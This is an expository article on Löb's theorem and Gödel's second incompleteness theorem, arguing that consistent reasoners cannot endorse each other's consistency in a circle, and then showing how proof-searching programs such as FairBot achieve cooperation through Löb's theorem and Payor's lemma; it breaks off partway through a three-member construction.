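# Can a Group of Self-Referential Reasoners Prove Its Own Soundness by Agreement?

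## Proof systems as reasoners, and what Löb's theorem forbids

Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic that Martin Löb published in 1955, implies that a consistent proof system with enough arithmetic cannot prove that everything it proves is true, even when everything it proves is true. Logicians sometimes treat such a system as a reasoner, an idealised agent who starts from fixed axioms and believes whatever follows from them. On that reading, the theorem limits how far a reasoner can trust itself, which raises the question of whether a group of reasoners could overcome that limit.

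Take two reasoners, A and B. Neither can prove itself sound, meaning that it proves only truths, but each can study the other's axioms and try to prove the other sound. If both succeeded, the pair would seem to have something neither could get alone. Can an exchange like this, between two reasoners or among many, ever amount to a proof that the group is sound? Part of the difficulty is that "the group proves" a statement could mean either that every member proves it or that it follows from all their axioms combined.

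### Reasoners as theories

The idea of treating a proof system as a reasoner comes from the logician Raymond Smullyan, whose puzzle book *Forever Undecided* (1987) builds up to Gödel's theorems through characters who reason about their own beliefs. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, quotes Smullyan's claim of "a complete parallelism" between logicians who believe propositions and mathematical systems that prove them. The formula □φ can mean either that a reasoner believes φ or that a system proves φ, and the same theorems hold under both readings.

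A reasoner is a formal theory, meaning a set of axioms that a computer program could list, together with everything that follows from them in classical logic. The axioms always include Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard theory of the whole numbers. PA has a few axioms for zero, successor, addition and multiplication, plus an induction axiom for each property expressible in the language of arithmetic: if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. There are infinitely many of these induction axioms, but a program can check whether a given sentence is one of them. Beyond PA, one member of a group may accept an axiom that another rejects.

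The model leaves out limits of time and memory. Believing something means eventually deriving it. Since there are infinitely many logical truths to derive, Smullyan concedes that his reasoners would have to be more or less immortal.

### Writing claims about proofs in arithmetic

PA's sentences are about numbers, so PA can express claims about proofs only if proofs are coded as numbers. A coding scheme gives every formula, and every finite sequence of formulas, its own number, and a program can convert between the expression and the number. A proof is a finite sequence of formulas, so each proof has a number too. A program can check whether a given sequence is a proof of φ from B's axioms. (If a program can only list B's axioms, the proof can include a record of how long the listing took to reach each axiom used.) Arithmetic has a formula for every relation that a program can decide, which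 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* discusses as representability. So there is a formula for "n codes a proof of φ from B's axioms", and putting "there is a number n such that" in front of it gives the sentence □_B φ, "B proves φ". We can drop the subscript when discussing only one reasoner.

If B proves φ, then some actual number n codes the proof. A can check this because the check is a finite calculation, and PA, which A includes, is enough to carry out any finite calculation. From "n codes a B-proof of φ" A infers that some number codes one, which is □_B φ. So whenever B proves φ, A proves that B proves φ. A can do this even if it rejects B's axioms, because it only has to verify what follows from them. Logicians call a sentence Σ1 if it asserts that there are numbers that pass a bounded, mechanical check like this one, and they call a theory Σ1-complete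 if it proves every true Σ1 sentence. All reasoners that include PA are Σ1-complete.

A can always confirm that B proves φ when it does, but A cannot always confirm that B does not prove φ. If B does not prove φ, A can show for each number that it does not code a B-proof of φ, but A may have no proof of the general statement that no number does. The consistency of B is a claim of this kind, since it means that no number codes a B-proof of a contradiction.

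### Consistency and soundness

Let ⊥ be a fixed absurdity such as 0 = 1. A is consistent if it does not prove ⊥, and the sentence ¬□_A ⊥, or Con(A) for short, expresses this in arithmetic. Soundness, the claim that everything A proves is true, is stronger, and no single sentence of arithmetic expresses it. Such a sentence would need a formula that picks out the true sentences of arithmetic, and Alfred Tarski showed that there isn't one. The usual substitute is the soundness schema for A, the infinite list of sentences □_A φ → φ, one for each sentence φ. The entry for φ = ⊥ is equivalent to Con(A), so a reasoner that proves the whole list for A also proves A consistent.

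The converse fails. For a counterexample, let D (for "doubter") have the axioms of PA plus the sentence □_PA ⊥, "PA is inconsistent". This theory appears in the exercises to *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of the textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness*. D is consistent, provided PA is. If D could derive a contradiction, then PA could refute the extra axiom and so prove Con(PA), which Gödel's second theorem (derived below) rules out. But D is unsound, because the extra axiom is false. D proves that some number codes a PA-proof of a contradiction. For each particular number, D also proves that that number does not, but no finite proof derives a contradiction from these theorems.

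D also proves its own inconsistency, □_D ⊥, because every proof in PA is a proof in D and D can verify this. Since D also proves ¬⊥, it refutes the instance □_D ⊥ → ⊥ of its own soundness schema. Smullyan similarly notes that a reasoner who believes himself inconsistent need not be inconsistent, but must have at least one false belief.

### Löb's theorem and its proof

The proof needs only a few facts about □. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a first version of them in 1939 and Löb streamlined it. For any reasoner A and any sentences φ and χ:

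- P1. If A proves φ, then A proves □φ.
- P2. A proves □(φ → χ) → (□φ → □χ).
- P3. A proves □φ → □□φ.

P1 is Σ1-completeness applied to A's own proofs. P2 holds because a proof of φ → χ, followed by a proof of φ and then the line χ, is a proof of χ, and PA can verify that this always works. P3 is P1 stated as something A proves about itself. Proving it requires carrying out the argument for P1 inside arithmetic, which takes about a dozen tedious pages according to the textbook chapter. The same work shows, more generally, that A proves σ → □_A σ for every Σ1 sentence σ. This matters for groups because σ can be □_B φ, so A proves that if B proves φ, then A proves that B proves φ.

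Smullyan calls reasoners whose beliefs obey these conditions "type 4". Reasoners of lower types have less self-awareness, and those of type 1 have only the propositional logic. There is no need for a type 5, because a reasoner of type 4 already knows that he is of type 4.

The last ingredient is self-reference, which comes from the diagonal lemma. For any formula F(x) with one free variable, there is a sentence ψ such that A proves ψ ↔ F(the code of ψ). The lemma gives only this provable equivalence, which is enough here, although people often describe ψ as a sentence that attributes F to itself.

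Löb's theorem states that if A proves □φ → φ, then A proves φ. For a suitable F, the lemma yields a sentence ψ equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". Then A proves each line below.

1. ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ), by the diagonal lemma.
2. ψ → (□ψ → φ), from line 1.
3. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)), from line 2 by P1.
4. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ), from line 3 by P2.
5. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ), from line 4 by P2.
6. □ψ → □□ψ, by P3.
7. □ψ → □φ, from lines 5 and 6.
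8. □φ → φ, the hypothesis of the theorem.
9. □ψ → φ, from lines 7 and 8.
10. ψ, from lines 1 and 9.
11. □ψ, from line 10 by P1.
12. φ, from lines 9 and 11.

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any φ, including false ones. The hypothesis is used only at line 8, where it turns "φ is provable" into "φ". A has then proved the right-hand side of line 1, and therefore ψ, from which φ follows. The argument has the same structure as Curry's paradox, in which the sentence "if this sentence is true, Santa Claus exists" seems to prove that Santa Claus exists. Löb's argument uses provability instead of truth, so it yields a theorem rather than a paradox.

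The converse is trivial, since a reasoner that proves φ also proves every statement of the form "if ψ, then φ". So A can prove an instance of its own soundness schema exactly when it already proves the sentence that instance is about. For example, Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington studied a strengthened form of Ramsey's theorem on colourings in 1977 that is true but not provable in PA. The statement "if PA proves this theorem, then it is true" holds both because the theorem is true and because PA does not prove it, yet PA cannot prove that statement either.

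Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had used a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked about a sentence H equivalent to its own provability (*Provability Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Since A proves H ↔ □H, it proves □H → H, and by Löb's theorem it proves H. Löb credited the general form of the result to an anonymous referee of his paper, who turned out to be Henkin.

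A can also carry out this reasoning about itself, so A proves □(□φ → φ) → □φ. In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that this principle, together with P1, P2 and ordinary propositional logic, generates every general law of provability that PA can prove in propositional terms. We can therefore often use boxes instead of codes when arguing about what reasoners can prove of their own provability.

By contrast, standard logics of knowledge follow ordinary usage and take as an axiom the entire schema "if an agent knows φ, then φ is true." Ahrenbach applies Löb's argument to these logics and shows that if the agents can form self-referential sentences and their knowledge obeys counterparts of P1 to P3, the axiom implies that they know every sentence, including contradictions.

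### Gödel's second theorem

Now let φ be ⊥. The sentence □⊥ → ⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, which is Con(A). So if A proves Con(A), then by Löb's theorem A proves ⊥. A consistent reasoner therefore does not prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931).

In Smullyan's version, a reasoner visits an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and a native tells him, "You will never believe that I am a knight." Suppose the visitor accepts the rules of the island and is sure of his own consistency. He reasons that if he ever believed the native was a knight, he would believe the native's claim that he doesn't believe it, but he would also notice that he does, and so he would be inconsistent. Since he is sure he is consistent, he concludes that he will never believe the native is a knight. That is what the native said, so the visitor now believes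 that the native is a knight. He then notices that he believes this and concludes that the native spoke falsely, so his confidence in his own consistency has made him inconsistent.

The visitor could avoid the problem by doubting the rules of the island. Smullyan adds that a mathematical system has no such option, because the diagonal lemma makes the equivalence a theorem.

The result depends on how one writes the claim. J. Barkley Rosser devised a variant notion of proof on which a proof of φ counts only if no proof of ¬φ has a smaller code. If A is consistent, Rosser's notion picks out exactly the same theorems as the ordinary one, yet A can prove "consistency" in Rosser's sense. Rosser's notion violates the provability conditions. *The Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2019) gives a consistency proof for PA that can be formalised in PA. The proof treats consistency as a scheme and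 never gathers it into the single formula Con(PA). Gödel's theorem concerns that formula, so the two results are compatible, and Löb's theorem is also unaffected. Whether Artemov's proof meets Hilbert's demand for a proof of consistency depends on what such a proof should look like. Reasoners who want to use one another's reliability as a premise inside a proof need the ordinary formula and the ordinary schema.

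### What a proof of one's own soundness would be worth

An inconsistent reasoner proves every sentence, including its own consistency and every instance of its soundness schema. So, as *The Unprovability of Consistency* observes, a reasoner's proof of its own consistency or soundness would be no evidence that it is consistent, even if some consistent reasoner could produce one. In fact, when a reasoner containing PA proves its own consistency, its listeners can conclude from Gödel's theorem that it is inconsistent.

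In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent from outside, using a form of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers, up to an infinite ordinal called ε₀. PA cannot prove this induction principle. Timothy Chow, in *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018), warns against asking too much of such proofs. Every consistency proof assumes something, and a sceptic can always ask for a proof of that too. A proof that A is consistent is evidence only for someone who already has some trust in whoever produced it. B's offer initially looked attractive because B is separate from A, and A may have independent reasons to trust B.

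A self-proof would still have been useful in practice. Suppose A shows by a general argument that a proof of φ exists, without writing the proof out. With the soundness schema, A could infer φ directly. This step is safe for a sound reasoner, because if it proves □φ, then □φ is true and a proof of φ exists. (The step is not safe for D, which proves □_D ⊥ but does not prove ⊥.) But A cannot prove in advance, for every φ, that the step is safe. An agent that wants to build a successor as capable as itself faces the same difficulty, which is called the Löbian obstacle.

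### Endorsement

To vouch for another reasoner can mean either of two things.

- A endorses B weakly if A proves Con(B).
- A endorses B strongly if A proves the soundness schema for B, that is, □_B φ → φ for every φ.

Strong endorsement implies weak endorsement, but A can endorse B weakly while being certain that B is wrong. The reasoner whose axioms are PA plus Con(PA) endorses the doubter, D, in this way. PA can prove Gödel's second theorem, so the reasoner can infer that PA does not prove Con(PA), and therefore that adding "PA is inconsistent" to PA produces no contradiction. This is Con(D), so the reasoner endorses D weakly, but it also proves that D's extra axiom is false.

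Weak endorsement still lets A rely on everything B proves of the form "every number passes such-and-such a mechanical check". Suppose A proves Con(B), and B proves a claim π of this form. If π were false, some number would fail the check, and B would find it by calculation and prove ¬π, so B would be inconsistent. A can follow this argument and conclude that π is true. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) states the general version, a series of increasingly strong consistency claims that starts with Con(B), each equivalent to soundness for a wider class of sentences than the last.

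Both definitions assume that the members know one another's axioms. In the model this means that when A proves something about B, the box □_B refers to a particular program that lists B's axioms. The choice of description matters because, as Łełyk and Walsh stress, any formal statement that a theory is sound depends on how the theory is presented. Consider the description "the axioms of PA in order, stopping before the first one that would allow a contradiction". If PA is consistent, this picks out exactly the axioms of PA, and it is easy to prove that whatever it picks out is consistent. But no program could list axioms by following this description, since it would have to determine at each step whether a contradiction is possible. Solomon Feferman showed in 1960 that Gödel's second theorem holds for consistent extensions of PA when the formula for the axioms is Σ1, which is what a computable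 listing provides.

A can know B's axioms without knowing that they are true, or even consistent. This knowledge allows A's axioms to mention B's while B's mention A's, because the diagonal lemma can define several theories at once in terms of one another. We can therefore write down two reasoners, each with an axiom that the other is sound, but this does not settle whether they are consistent.

If A and B have the same axioms under the same listing, then A proves its own consistency when it endorses B, so both are inconsistent. Both are also inconsistent if A endorses B and B proves everything A proves, because B can then prove its own consistency. Two consistent reasoners can therefore endorse each other only if each can prove something the other cannot.

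## The view that a circle of endorsement proves nothing

The most pessimistic view is that reasoners with different axioms can never successfully vouch for each other in a circle, however many take part. For consistency and soundness, a theorem supports this view. Consistent reasoners cannot form a finite circle in which each member proves the next one consistent and the last proves the first consistent. Łełyk and Walsh present this as an immediate consequence of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, since the first member could otherwise combine the consistency proofs into a proof of its own consistency. The result assumes only that the members have a computable listing of their axioms and a modest amount of arithmetic.

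### Two reasoners

Suppose that A proves Con(B) and B proves Con(A). A can then argue as follows. If A were inconsistent, some number would code a proof of ⊥ from A's axioms. B could find that number by calculation and so prove that A is inconsistent. Since B also proves that A is consistent, B would be inconsistent. But A has proved that B is consistent, so A concludes that A is consistent too. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent reasoner can prove its own consistency.

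In symbols, A proves each line below.

1. □_B ¬□_A ⊥, because B proves Con(A) and A can check the proof.
2. □_A ⊥ → □_B □_A ⊥, because □_A ⊥ is a Σ1 sentence.
3. □_A ⊥ → □_B ⊥, from lines 1 and 2 by P2 for B.
4. ¬□_B ⊥, which is Con(B), by hypothesis.
5. ¬□_A ⊥, which is Con(A), from lines 3 and 4.

Exchanging the names shows that B is inconsistent too.

Line 2 needs the most justification, because A must prove that if A is inconsistent, B proves that it is. It is enough for A to prove that B contains elementary arithmetic, a fragment of PA. Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, point out that this fragment has finitely many axioms and proves its own Σ1-completeness. A can therefore check that B derives those axioms, and line 2 follows. Becker (2025), in *Non-Wellfounded and Labelled Sequent Calculi for Bimodal Provability Logics*, lists the general law, □_A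 φ → □_B □_A φ, among the axioms of the logic CS. The laws of CS hold for any two theories that contain elementary arithmetic, so the proof does not depend on a special choice of A and B.

Two consistent reasoners cannot both endorse each other. If A proves Con(B) and B proves Con(A), then A can validly infer Con(A) from its own proof and the fact that B has proved Con(A), but no consistent reasoner can prove its own consistency. The usual objection to mutual vouching, that it begs the question by having A trust B because B trusts A, does not apply here because A never takes B's word for anything.

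PA can carry out the whole argument for any particular A and B. An outsider who has checked both endorsements can therefore conclude that both reasoners are inconsistent, so a completed circle is a reason to distrust its members.

### Circles of any length

Weak endorsement is transitive: if A proves Con(B) and B proves Con(C), then A proves Con(C). As in the argument above, if C were inconsistent, B would prove that it was. Since B also proves Con(C), B would then be inconsistent, which A has ruled out.

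In a circle R₁, R₂, …, Rₙ, each member endorses the next and Rₙ endorses R₁. R₁ proves Con(R₂) directly and, by transitivity, Con(R₃) and so on round the circle to Con(R₁). R₁ is therefore inconsistent. The same argument applies to every member, so all of them are inconsistent. If even one member of a proposed circle is consistent, at least one endorsement must be missing, although the theorem does not show which.

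The same reasoning covers groups that are not arranged in a circle. In any finite group of consistent reasoners, at least one member has no endorser within the group, meaning that no member has proved its consistency. Suppose everyone had an endorser. Then we could start with any member, move to someone who endorses it, then to someone who endorses that one, and so on. In a finite group this walk must eventually return to a member it has already visited, and the part between the two visits is a circle. (In an infinite group the walk need never return.) Following the endorsements in the other direction shows that some member endorses nobody in the group.

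Logicians use this argument to compare theories. Pakhomov and Lazar (2026), in *A Reflection Calculus for Bar Induction and the Linearity of Consistency Strength*, give conditions under which two rankings of a family of theories coincide, one based on proofs of consistency and the other on proofs of a form of soundness. They have to exclude the case in which the rankings put two theories in opposite orders. In that case, one theory would prove the other consistent, the other would prove the first sound, and one of them would therefore prove its own consistency.

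### The strong form

Strong endorsement implies weak endorsement, so the theorem already rules out circles of reasoners that prove one another's soundness schemas. A separate proof explains more about why such circles fail.

Suppose A proves □_B φ → φ for every φ, and B proves □_A φ → φ for every φ. Whenever B proves a sentence φ, A can check the proof, so A proves □_B φ and, by the schema, φ itself. A therefore proves everything B proves. *Proof Theory for Bimodal Provability Logics* (Sierra Miranda and Studer, 2026) records this as a general law for any theory that proves another sound. By the same argument, B proves everything A proves, so the two have the same theorems. B's theorems include □_A φ → φ for every φ, so A proves its own soundness schema. By Löb's theorem, A then proves every φ, including ⊥, and so does B.

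Even if A and B start with very different axioms, complete trust in both directions means that they prove the same theorems, so A's trust in B is trust in itself. The same holds for a longer circle, because each member proves everything the next one proves, so they all prove the same theorems.

*Naturalistic trust among AIs*, a post about automated provers that use one another's results, illustrates the problem with such an arrangement through a story. A mathematician accepts a theorem because her thesis advisor vouches for it, the advisor accepted it from her own advisor, and so on back forever, without anyone having proved the theorem. In a circle, two people are enough: A would accept φ because B has proved it, and B because A has. Formal proofs start from axioms, so no theorem can rest only on a proof that rests on itself. But by Löb's theorem, axioms that license this mutual deference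 for every φ also prove every φ outright. The post gives the one-member case, PA plus a schema asserting the soundness of the resulting theory, which is inconsistent. The diagonal lemma also lets us define a pair of theories, each consisting of PA plus a soundness schema for the other, and both are inconsistent.

Suppose that A and B trust each other about a single sentence φ, so that A proves □_B φ → φ and B proves □_A φ → φ. A can reason that if A proves φ, then B proves that A does, and so B proves φ as well. So A proves □_A φ → □_B φ. Since A also proves □_B φ → φ, it proves □_A φ → φ, and by Löb's theorem it proves φ. By the same argument, B proves φ. Two reasoners can therefore trust each other about φ exactly when both of them prove φ. The two-member theorem is the case φ = ⊥.

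### An example with three theories

Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is a standard axiom system for most of mathematics. Certain sets serve as the whole numbers, and ZF proves PA's axioms about them. Let V, for "voucher", be the theory whose axioms are those of PA plus Con(ZF). Assume that ZF is consistent. Then V's extra axiom is true, and V is sound.

In one such circle, V endorses ZF, ZF endorses PA, and PA endorses V. V endorses ZF because Con(ZF) is one of its axioms. ZF endorses PA strongly. The whole numbers form a set in ZF, and ZF can use that set to define truth for sentences of arithmetic. It can then prove that PA's axioms are true and that the rules of logic lead from truths only to truths.

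Only PA's endorsement of V fails. If PA proved Con(V), then by transitivity it would prove Con(ZF), and from that Con(PA). If the circle is reversed, two endorsements fail. PA would have to endorse ZF, which would again give it a proof of Con(PA), and ZF would have to endorse V, which would give ZF a proof of Con(ZF). The table lists every endorsement among the three.

| Endorser | PA | ZF | V |
|---|---|---|---|
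| PA | no | no | no |
| ZF | strongly | no | no |
| V | weakly | weakly | no |

V endorses PA only weakly, although ZF endorses it strongly. Suppose that V proved the whole soundness schema for PA. One instance of the schema is that if PA proves ¬Con(ZF), then ¬Con(ZF). V has Con(ZF) as an axiom, so it would infer that PA does not prove ¬Con(ZF). This means that adding Con(ZF) to PA produces no contradiction, which is Con(V), so V would have proved its own consistency. By the same argument, no consistent reasoner with only finitely many axioms beyond PA's can prove PA's soundness schema, though it may prove PA consistent. If V strongly endorsed ZF, it would inherit ZF's proof of the schema for PA, so V does not strongly endorse ZF either. A chain of endorsements that includes even one weak endorsement may therefore guarantee only consistency.

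### Why changing the group does not help

Strengthening the member that failed does not complete the circle. If we replace PA with PA′, whose axioms are PA plus Con(V), then PA′ endorses V, which endorses ZF. But ZF does not endorse PA′, because if it did, it would prove Con(V) and then Con(ZF). Any other choice of axioms also leaves an endorsement missing, since the proof assumed nothing about what the members prove beyond elementary arithmetic.

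Nor does it help for the endorser to have a different outlook. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* explains that the system behind Gentzen's proof of Con(PA) is neither stronger nor weaker than PA, since it lacks some of PA's theorems and has others that PA lacks, including induction up to ε₀. PA still cannot prove that system's consistency in return, because the system has enough arithmetic for the no-circle theorem to apply. Walsh (2021), in *On the Hierarchy of Natural Theories*, also notes that some pairs of consistent theories are incomparable in consistency strength, meaning that over a suitable base theory neither one's consistency implies the other's. If A proved Con(B), the base theory could show that the consistency of A implies that of B, so neither of two incomparable theories can endorse the other. All the known examples are artificial ones built with self-reference, whereas the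 theories that mathematicians use seem to be linearly ordered by consistency strength.

Adding members does not help, because someone always remains without an endorser. Suppose A and B appoint a stronger reasoner, C, to vouch for both of them. C may well succeed, but neither A nor B can then vouch for C. A fourth reasoner could vouch for C, but would then have no endorser.

Repeated checking looks more promising because each round can make the reasoners stronger. Let A₀ and B₀ be sound reasoners. In the first round, each adds an axiom that the other is consistent, so A₁ is A₀ plus Con(B₀) and B₁ is B₀ plus Con(A₀). They repeat this in every later round. All the added axioms are true, so both reasoners remain sound as they grow stronger. But A₁ has proved the consistency of B₀, and its partner is now B₁. After every round, each reasoner has proved the consistency of an earlier version of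 the other.

Even infinitely many rounds do not let the two reasoners prove each other consistent. Let A* have all the axioms that A acquires in any round, and define B* likewise for B. For each n, A* proves that Bₙ is consistent. If A* also proved Con(B*), the proof would use only finitely many axioms, so some Aₙ would already prove it. But B* proves Con(Aₙ), since B added that axiom in the next round. Aₙ and B* would then be two consistent reasoners that endorse each other, which is impossible.

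The process can continue past infinity, with A and B adding axioms about A* and B*. Alan Turing studied the version for a single theory, which repeatedly adds its own consistency statement. His main result is that, for every true sentence of the form "every number passes this mechanical check", which includes every true consistency claim, the process can be set up so that PA proves the sentence in the first round after infinitely many. Turing himself wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value". Walsh explains why it is less useful than it sounds. After infinitely many rounds, one has to choose a description of the theory reached so far, and Turing's proof builds the truth of the sentence into that description. The consistency statements contribute nothing, and nobody could tell what the resulting theory is committed to without already knowing whether the sentence is true.

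The rounds also require more than consistency at the start. *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019) gives 1-consistency as the condition for repeatedly adding consistency statements. A 1-consistent theory proves no false Σ1 sentences. The doubter D fails this condition because it has the axiom that PA is inconsistent. If D's partner is PA, D adds the true sentence Con(PA) in the first round. This contradicts D's axiom, so D, which was consistent, becomes inconsistent.

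### What the theorem leaves open

Endorsement in one direction is common. ZF proves PA's soundness schema, and PA proves the schema for each weaker theory that restricts induction to formulas up to a fixed complexity. Becker reports that a single logic, ER, captures the propositional laws of provability for all these pairs. ER is also maximal, meaning that no pair of consistent theories obeys all its laws and further ones. In particular, no such pair can obey the laws of one-way strong endorsement and also a law of strong endorsement in return.

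A weaker reasoner can even verify that a stronger one has endorsed it. In an online discussion about PA and ZF, the mathematician John Baez (2020, *Consistency proofs*) compared PA to someone who cannot prove himself right but can say, "I can prove that my big brother can prove it". Todd Trimble replied that the big brother is "prone to making bolder claims than I make". PA proves □_ZF Con(PA), but getting from there to Con(PA) requires trusting ZF, whose assumptions go well beyond PA's.

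Circles of conditional endorsement also exist. ZFC is ZF with the axiom of choice added. In the same discussion, Oscar Cunningham pointed out that PA proves Con(ZF) → Con(ZFC). The converse is immediate, since every proof in ZF is also a proof in ZFC. Each theory can therefore prove that it is consistent if the other is. This is useful to anyone who already accepts ZF and wonders whether adding the axiom of choice could introduce a contradiction. But the two conditionals don't prove that either theory is consistent, and both would still hold if both theories were inconsistent.

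The theorem also depends on the provability conditions, and it does not apply to some very weak theories. Boucher (2005), in *Is Con_Q provable in Q?*, offers as an example of a theory that proves its own consistency an arithmetic with induction but no axiom that every number has a successor. Changing the consistency statement also avoids the theorem, but it can make endorsements pointless. The blog post *strikingly simple consistency statement* (2009) describes a version due to Andrzej Mostowski, in which a proof counts only if it is not a proof of 0 = 1. This does not change what a consistent theory can prove. But "no proof that counts is a proof of 0 = 1" is now true by definition, so every reasoner can prove it about every other reasoner, even an inconsistent one. A group can therefore complete a circle of such endorsements without learning anything about its members.

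Finally, the theorem concerns what individual members prove about one another's consistency or soundness, so it does not settle what a group may conclude by voting or by pooling its axioms. It also does not rule out agreement about other claims. Two reasoners can trust each other about φ when both prove φ, and this is harmless for any φ that consistent reasoners can prove. Such agreement is more interesting when φ describes what the reasoners will do, because their proofs may then help determine whether φ is true.

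## The view that agreement can prove what the agreement brings about

Two reasoners who trust each other about a sentence φ both end up proving φ. If φ is about something they cannot influence, such as whether their axioms are consistent, nothing they do can justify that trust. But if φ describes their own future behaviour, each can adopt the policy of making its part of φ true once it finds a suitable proof. Their policies then make it true that if φ is provable, φ holds, and anyone who knows the policies can check this. On this view, a group can prove some claims about itself by mutual checking, because its members make the claims true by acting on the result.

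### Two programs that look for each other's cooperation

The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

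In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz studied a version in which the players are programs that read each other's source code before choosing. A program can then cooperate with exact copies of itself and defect against all other programs. When two copies play each other, neither side would do better with a different program. But an extra comment in one program's code is enough to make them defect.

In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues studied a more tolerant program, FairBot, which looks for a proof in PA that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if there is such a proof and defects otherwise. It's hard to guess what two FairBots will do when they meet, because each seems to need the other to commit first. Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and at first none of them gave the right answer with a valid argument. *Inside the mind of a fair player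 cooperating* (2026) describes the apparent problem as a circle of suspicion, in which each player might defect because the other might.

Two FairBots cooperate. Let A and B be FairBots, possibly with different code, and let a and b be the sentences "A cooperates with B" and "B cooperates with A". PA can express what each program does, so it proves a ↔ □b and b ↔ □a, where □ means provability in PA. Let g be a ∧ b, "both cooperate". PA proves each line below.

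1. □g → (□a ∧ □b), by P1 and P2.
2. (□a ∧ □b) → g, from the definitions of the two programs.
3. □g → g, from lines 1 and 2.
4. g, from line 3 by Löb's theorem.

Löb's theorem is usually cited as a limit on self-trust. Here PA proves □g → g from the definitions of two programs, without assuming anything about its own soundness, and g then follows by the theorem.

The cooperation does not depend on PA's soundness either. Once a PA-proof of b exists, A by design finds it and cooperates. Soundness matters for A's safety, because if PA proves only truths, A never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Critch calls a program with this property unexploitable.

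The agreement "brings about" cooperation in the sense that each program acts on a proof about both of them, without influencing the other. Critch imagines two FairBots running in separate rooms and printing their answers at the same moment, so neither answer can affect the other. It is still impossible for one to gain by defecting while the other cooperates, because FairBot cooperates only if it has proved that its opponent will too.

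### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a lemma that gives cooperation without Löb's theorem, and *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (Critch, 2023) applies it to groups. The lemma states that if a reasoner proves □(□x → x) → x, then it proves x. The reasoner proves each line below.

1. x → (□x → x), a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x), from line 1 by P1 and P2.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the hypothesis of the lemma.
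4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), from line 4 by P1.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Line 4 is the hypothesis of Löb's theorem, so we could finish by applying that theorem. We do not need it, however, because x follows directly from line 5 and Payor's hypothesis. The proof uses P1 and P2 but not P3, and it does not use the diagonal lemma to construct an auxiliary sentence like the ψ in Löb's proof. Critch compares this proof's six lines with about 18 for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem.

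Self-reference is still needed in the useful cases, where the truth of x depends on whether x is provable. Constructing such a sentence requires either the diagonal lemma or programs that can refer to their own code.

### From pairs to groups

Critch's theorem covers groups whose members have different axioms. Take three programs, A, B and C, each of which searches for proofs in its own extension of PA. Let a, b and c be the sentences that they cooperate, and let g be a ∧ b ∧ c, "everyone cooperates". Write Eφ for consensus provability, the claim that every member proves φ. Each member follows a rule, and PA can verify that it does:

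- □_A(Eg → g) → a
- □_B(Eg → g) → b
- □_C(Eg → g) → c

A member cooperates if it proves "if all of us prove that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates". Under these rules, PA proves g, so every member proves g and everyone cooperates.

Together, the three rules imply that if every member proves Eg → g, then every member cooperates, or in symbols, E(Eg → g) → g. This is the hypothesis of Payor's lemma, with E in place of □ and g in place of x. The lemma applies because E obeys P1 and P2. Every member proves whatever PA proves, and PA can verify this. Also, if every member proves both φ → χ and φ, then every member proves χ.

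Suppose every member had proved g. Then every member could also prove the conditional Eg → g, since a conditional follows from its conclusion. By the rules, everyone would cooperate, so g would be true. This argument establishes Eg → g, and every member can carry it out. Each has then proved what its rule requires, so each cooperates.

Consensus provability is provability in a theory. Critch notes that if each member adds finitely many axioms to PA, the group's theory is PA plus the axiom that all of A's axioms hold, or all of B's, or all of C's. This theory is no stronger than any member's, whereas pooling the members' axioms gives a theory at least as strong as every member's. The members can therefore agree to cooperate even if their axioms conflict. If one has the axiom Con(PA) and another has its negation, the pooled theory is inconsistent, but the proof of g uses only what the members'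 theories share.

Critch describes cooperation of this kind as unexploitable, which is correct when all the members use the same sound proof system. Eg is then □g, so a member that cooperates because it has proved □g → g has also proved g, by Löb's theorem, and g is true.

When members use different proof systems, the rule can make one of them cooperate with a defector. Suppose that A searches for proofs in ZF, and that B, whose proof system is PA, always defects. Both ZF and PA can prove that B defects, so both refute g. Because ZF also proves that PA is consistent, A can prove that PA does not prove g. Eg is therefore false, and A can prove the conditional Eg → g, which is trivially true. A's rule then makes it cooperate, even though it can prove that B will defect.

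A can avoid this by cooperating only if it proves g itself, as FairBot does. If every member follows that rule, PA still proves Eg → g. Cooperation then follows from the version of Löb's theorem for consensus provability, but the shorter proof by Payor's lemma no longer works.

### Payor's own constructions

*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023) gives several other ways to organise the checking. In these, everyone searches for proofs in the same system, which we can take to be PA.

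In the simplest case, B cooperates if it proves a, the statement that A cooperates. A cooperates if it proves □a → b, which means "if my cooperation is provable, B will cooperate". This conditional is B's rule, so A can prove it by examining B. A therefore cooperates, PA can verify that it does, and so B cooperates too.

An earlier attempt had A look for a proof of a → b instead. That also works, but only because A never cooperates without a provable reason. If A might cooperate for reasons B couldn't verify, a would not guarantee □a, and A might be unable to show that its cooperation would lead to B's. Payor's change avoids this problem by having A consider only provable cooperation.

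In a group of three, each member can follow a rule to cooperate whenever it can prove that, if its own cooperation is provable, the other two will cooperate. A's rule is □(□a → (b ∧ c)) → a, and the rules for B and C have the same form. The proof that all three cooperate sets aside one member at a time.

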